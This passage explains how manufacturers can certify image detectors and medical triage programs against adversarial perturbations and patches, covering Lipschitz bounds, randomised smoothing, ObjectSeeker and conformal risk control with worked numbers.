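This is called a Lipschitz condition. An attacker with a budget of $e$ can then lower a score by at most $Le$. As shown earlier, recall under attack is at least $R(t+d)$ if no score falls by more than $d$. Setting $d = Le$ gives

$$R_{\text{attack}}(t) \ge R(t + Le)$$

A manufacturer can measure the right-hand side on an ordinary test set, and the limit holds even if the attacker knows everything about the network.

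Suppose someone proved that changing each pixel by one brightness level moves the score of Annalise's program by no more than 0.022. At the published threshold of 0.060162, the program would then still flag every bleed that scored at least 0.082162 before the attack. The summary lists a sensitivity of 89.8% at the slightly higher threshold of 0.082652, so sensitivity on the test scans would be at least 89.8% under any attack of that size.

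Nobody has published such a limit for the program, and it would probably be far larger. In the invented linear model from earlier, a change of one brightness level could shift the raw sum by 4.8. With a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a raw sum of 0, only tumours with an original raw sum of at least 4.8 (a score of about 0.992) are safe. If 30% of tumours score that high, the guaranteed sensitivity is 30%.

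Finding $L$ for a real network is difficult. One method bounds each layer and multiplies the bounds. If each of 50 layers can enlarge a change by a factor of up to 1.2, the product is about 9,100, even if the network never enlarges a change to an image that much. A guarantee based on this product is correct, but too loose to be useful.

Verification programs work on one image at a time and can do better. They start with the range of values each pixel could take under attack and calculate a range for every number inside the network. In simple versions of the method, these ranges tend to grow too wide because the calculation ignores how the numbers are related. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, for example, $a - a$ is always 0, but subtracting the two ranges separately gives anything from −1 to 1. More careful methods account for these relations but need much more computation, which is why the competition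 that Valentin cited used such small images and networks.

For detectors that draw boxes, the bound above is incomplete because it covers only the score of one fixed candidate. An attack might leave that score above the threshold but move the box off the pedestrian, or it might raise the score of a badly placed box so that duplicate removal deletes the good one. A complete guarantee has to cover the box's position and all the boxes that compete with it.

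### Certificates from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and combines the results. This avoids having to analyse the network. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, extended the method from classifiers to object detectors by taking the median of the results.

The median is useful because an attacker can move it only so far. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $\epsilon$ the largest permitted change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Chiang and colleagues prove that the median after any such attack lies between two percentiles of the results for the original image:

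$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

They use $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.36$, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. For a confidence score, this means a tumour's score stays above the threshold if at least 92.5% of the noisy copies of the original scan score above it. The proof depends only on the noise, so the network can have any design.

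For a detector, the system computes a median for each edge of each box. To do this, it must match boxes across noisy copies, even though the detector returns lists that differ in length and order. Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by class and region, then sort them by position. They certify a detection if the class cannot change and even the worst box allowed by the limits on its edges overlaps the object by at least 0.5.

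| Detector | AP, original | AP, smoothed | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Smoothing lowers YOLOv3's ordinary AP by about a third, and the guaranteed AP is very small. It also requires 2,000 runs of the detector per image. If each run takes 10 milliseconds, one video frame takes 20 seconds.

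True performance under attack is probably better than 4.2%. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector within the budget, recall fell by only 1.1%. They plausibly conclude that their bound is loose, but a stronger attack might have lowered recall further, since theirs took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies.

The budget is also tiny. A 640 by 480 colour image has 921,600 values, so a budget of 0.36 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) allows a change of about a tenth of a brightness level per value if the attacker spreads it evenly. Changing every value by 2 levels would take about 20 times the budget. A 50 by 50 pixel patch that changes each value by half the full range would take 120 times the budget. In the ARMOR experiments, a smoothed detector gave cars an average score of only 0.46 when they carried an unoptimised patch of random pixels.

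Smoothing suits triage software better than it suits a car. A program that gives each case one score has no boxes to match across copies, and it doesn't have to process 30 images a second. But if each copy took a second to process, 2,000 copies in sequence would take 33 minutes, a long delay for an alert about a brain bleed. The hospital would need either many processors or far fewer copies, and fewer copies would weaken the guarantee.

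### Certificates for patches

A patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a guarantee against it needs a different kind of proof. ObjectSeeker, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs the detector on copies of the image, each with a different part covered, and pools the resulting boxes. If the covered part contains the whole patch, the attacker hasn't influenced the rest of that copy. The system can certify a pedestrian if, for every possible patch location, there is at least one copy in which the patch is hidden and the detector still finds the pedestrian.

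The hardest case is a patch on the pedestrian's own body, because covering the patch also covers part of the person, and the detector has to recognise the person from what is still visible. A small patch on a nearby wall is much easier to deal with.

The ARMOR researchers list multiple or large patches as ObjectSeeker's weakness. Such an attack doesn't disprove the guarantee if the certificate assumed one patch of limited size, but it shows that the assumption matters, since a person can wear two patches or a patterned coat. Covering the pattern on clothing like *AdvSerial*'s leaves the system almost nothing to detect.

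An attack that stays within the certificate's conditions can also reduce recall substantially. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians without an attack and its certificate covers 50%. An attack could lower recall to 55% without contradicting the certificate, by hiding only pedestrians whose detection was never guaranteed. A manufacturer should therefore publish certified recall next to clean recall, along with the size and number of patches that the certificate allows.

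### Guarantees on the average miss rate

Conformal risk control gives a different guarantee, and it works with existing detectors at almost no computing cost. The manufacturer collects $n$ labelled images and calculates, for each threshold $\tau$, the average share of objects missed per image, $\hat R(\tau)$. It then chooses the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

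where $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable miss rate. With 199 images and a limit of 20%, the average miss rate on those images must be no more than 19.6%. The small reduction allows for the chance that the next image is unusually hard. On average, the detector will then miss at most 20% of the objects in a new image.

The proof assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, as if it had been shuffled in with them. Taylor and colleagues found that weather alone can violate this assumption. With a 20% limit on the miss rate, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On a second dataset, keeping the miss rate to 20% at night produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to act on.

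No threshold could guarantee 95% recall, even without an attack, because the detector never produced a matching box for 11% to 18% of objects with the minimum score set as low as 0.001.

The method looks more practical in medicine. Taylor and colleagues cite a lung-nodule study by Hulsman and colleagues (2025), in which a threshold chosen this way found 91.35% of the nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, with 2.25 false positives per scan. For a set that included nodules with less agreement, false positives rose to 118 per scan. A manufacturer could thus make the same guarantee look practical or impractical by its choice of reference standard.

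An attacked image is not exchangeable with clean ones, because the attacker chose the change after the manufacturer set the threshold. A version of the theorem that covers changed conditions adds an allowance that grows with the statistical distance between the old and new images. That distance can be large even when a person sees no difference, and the allowance can then be so large that the guarantee would hold even if the detector missed everything. Calibrating on attacked images would extend the guarantee to that attack, but not to one that an adaptive attacker designs afterwards.

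A manufacturer could combine the two kinds of guarantee. It would first use smoothing or a Lipschitz limit to calculate the lowest score that any attack within the budget could produce for each calibration scan, then apply conformal risk control to those scores instead of the original ones. Suppose 240 of 300 tumours, each in a separate scan, have a lowest possible score of at least 0.3. The formula gives 20.3% at that threshold, which meets a limit of 21% set in advance. The manufacturer could then claim an average sensitivity of at least 79% for new patients from the same population, under any attack within the budget.

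The fourth view requires this kind of claim, but supporting it takes a network whose lowest possible scores stay above a threshold that healthy patients rarely reach. Chiang and colleagues' certified AP of 4.2% suggests that the general-purpose detectors they tested were far from meeting this condition. A single-score medical product with signed files and a very small perturbation budget has a better chance of meeting it.
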